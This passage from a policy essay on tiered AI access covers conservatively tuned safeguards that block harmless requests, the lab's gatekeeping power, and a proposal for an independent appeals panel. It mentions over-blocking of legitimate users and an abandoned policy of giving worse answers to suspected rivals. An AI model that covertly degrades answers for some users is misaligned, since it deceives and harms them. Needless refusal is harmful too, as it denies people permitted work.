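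A deadline can also lead a lab to block more requests than it needs to. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", knowing that they would block some harmless requests. When a lab can't wait for better safeguards, tiering lets it shift part of the burden of hurrying onto legitimate users. That is better than letting attackers through, provided the lab keeps improving the classifier once the model is earning revenue.

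Tiering does the least to limit the lab's power. More people get access than under a fully restricted release, but the lab still decides which requests are dangerous and whose work is legitimate. The lab can also add restrictions without telling users, such as Anthropic's abandoned policy of giving worse answers to people who seemed to be building rival AI.

An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic will again make the decision. Involving the government in the highest tier adds a second gatekeeper, which may make it even harder for a refused applicant to learn who objected. An independent panel could hear appeals and publish statistics on refusals by country and type of organisation. It could overrule a lab that had wrongly rejected a small hospital in Kenya, for example, without requiring the lab to publish the model's weights.
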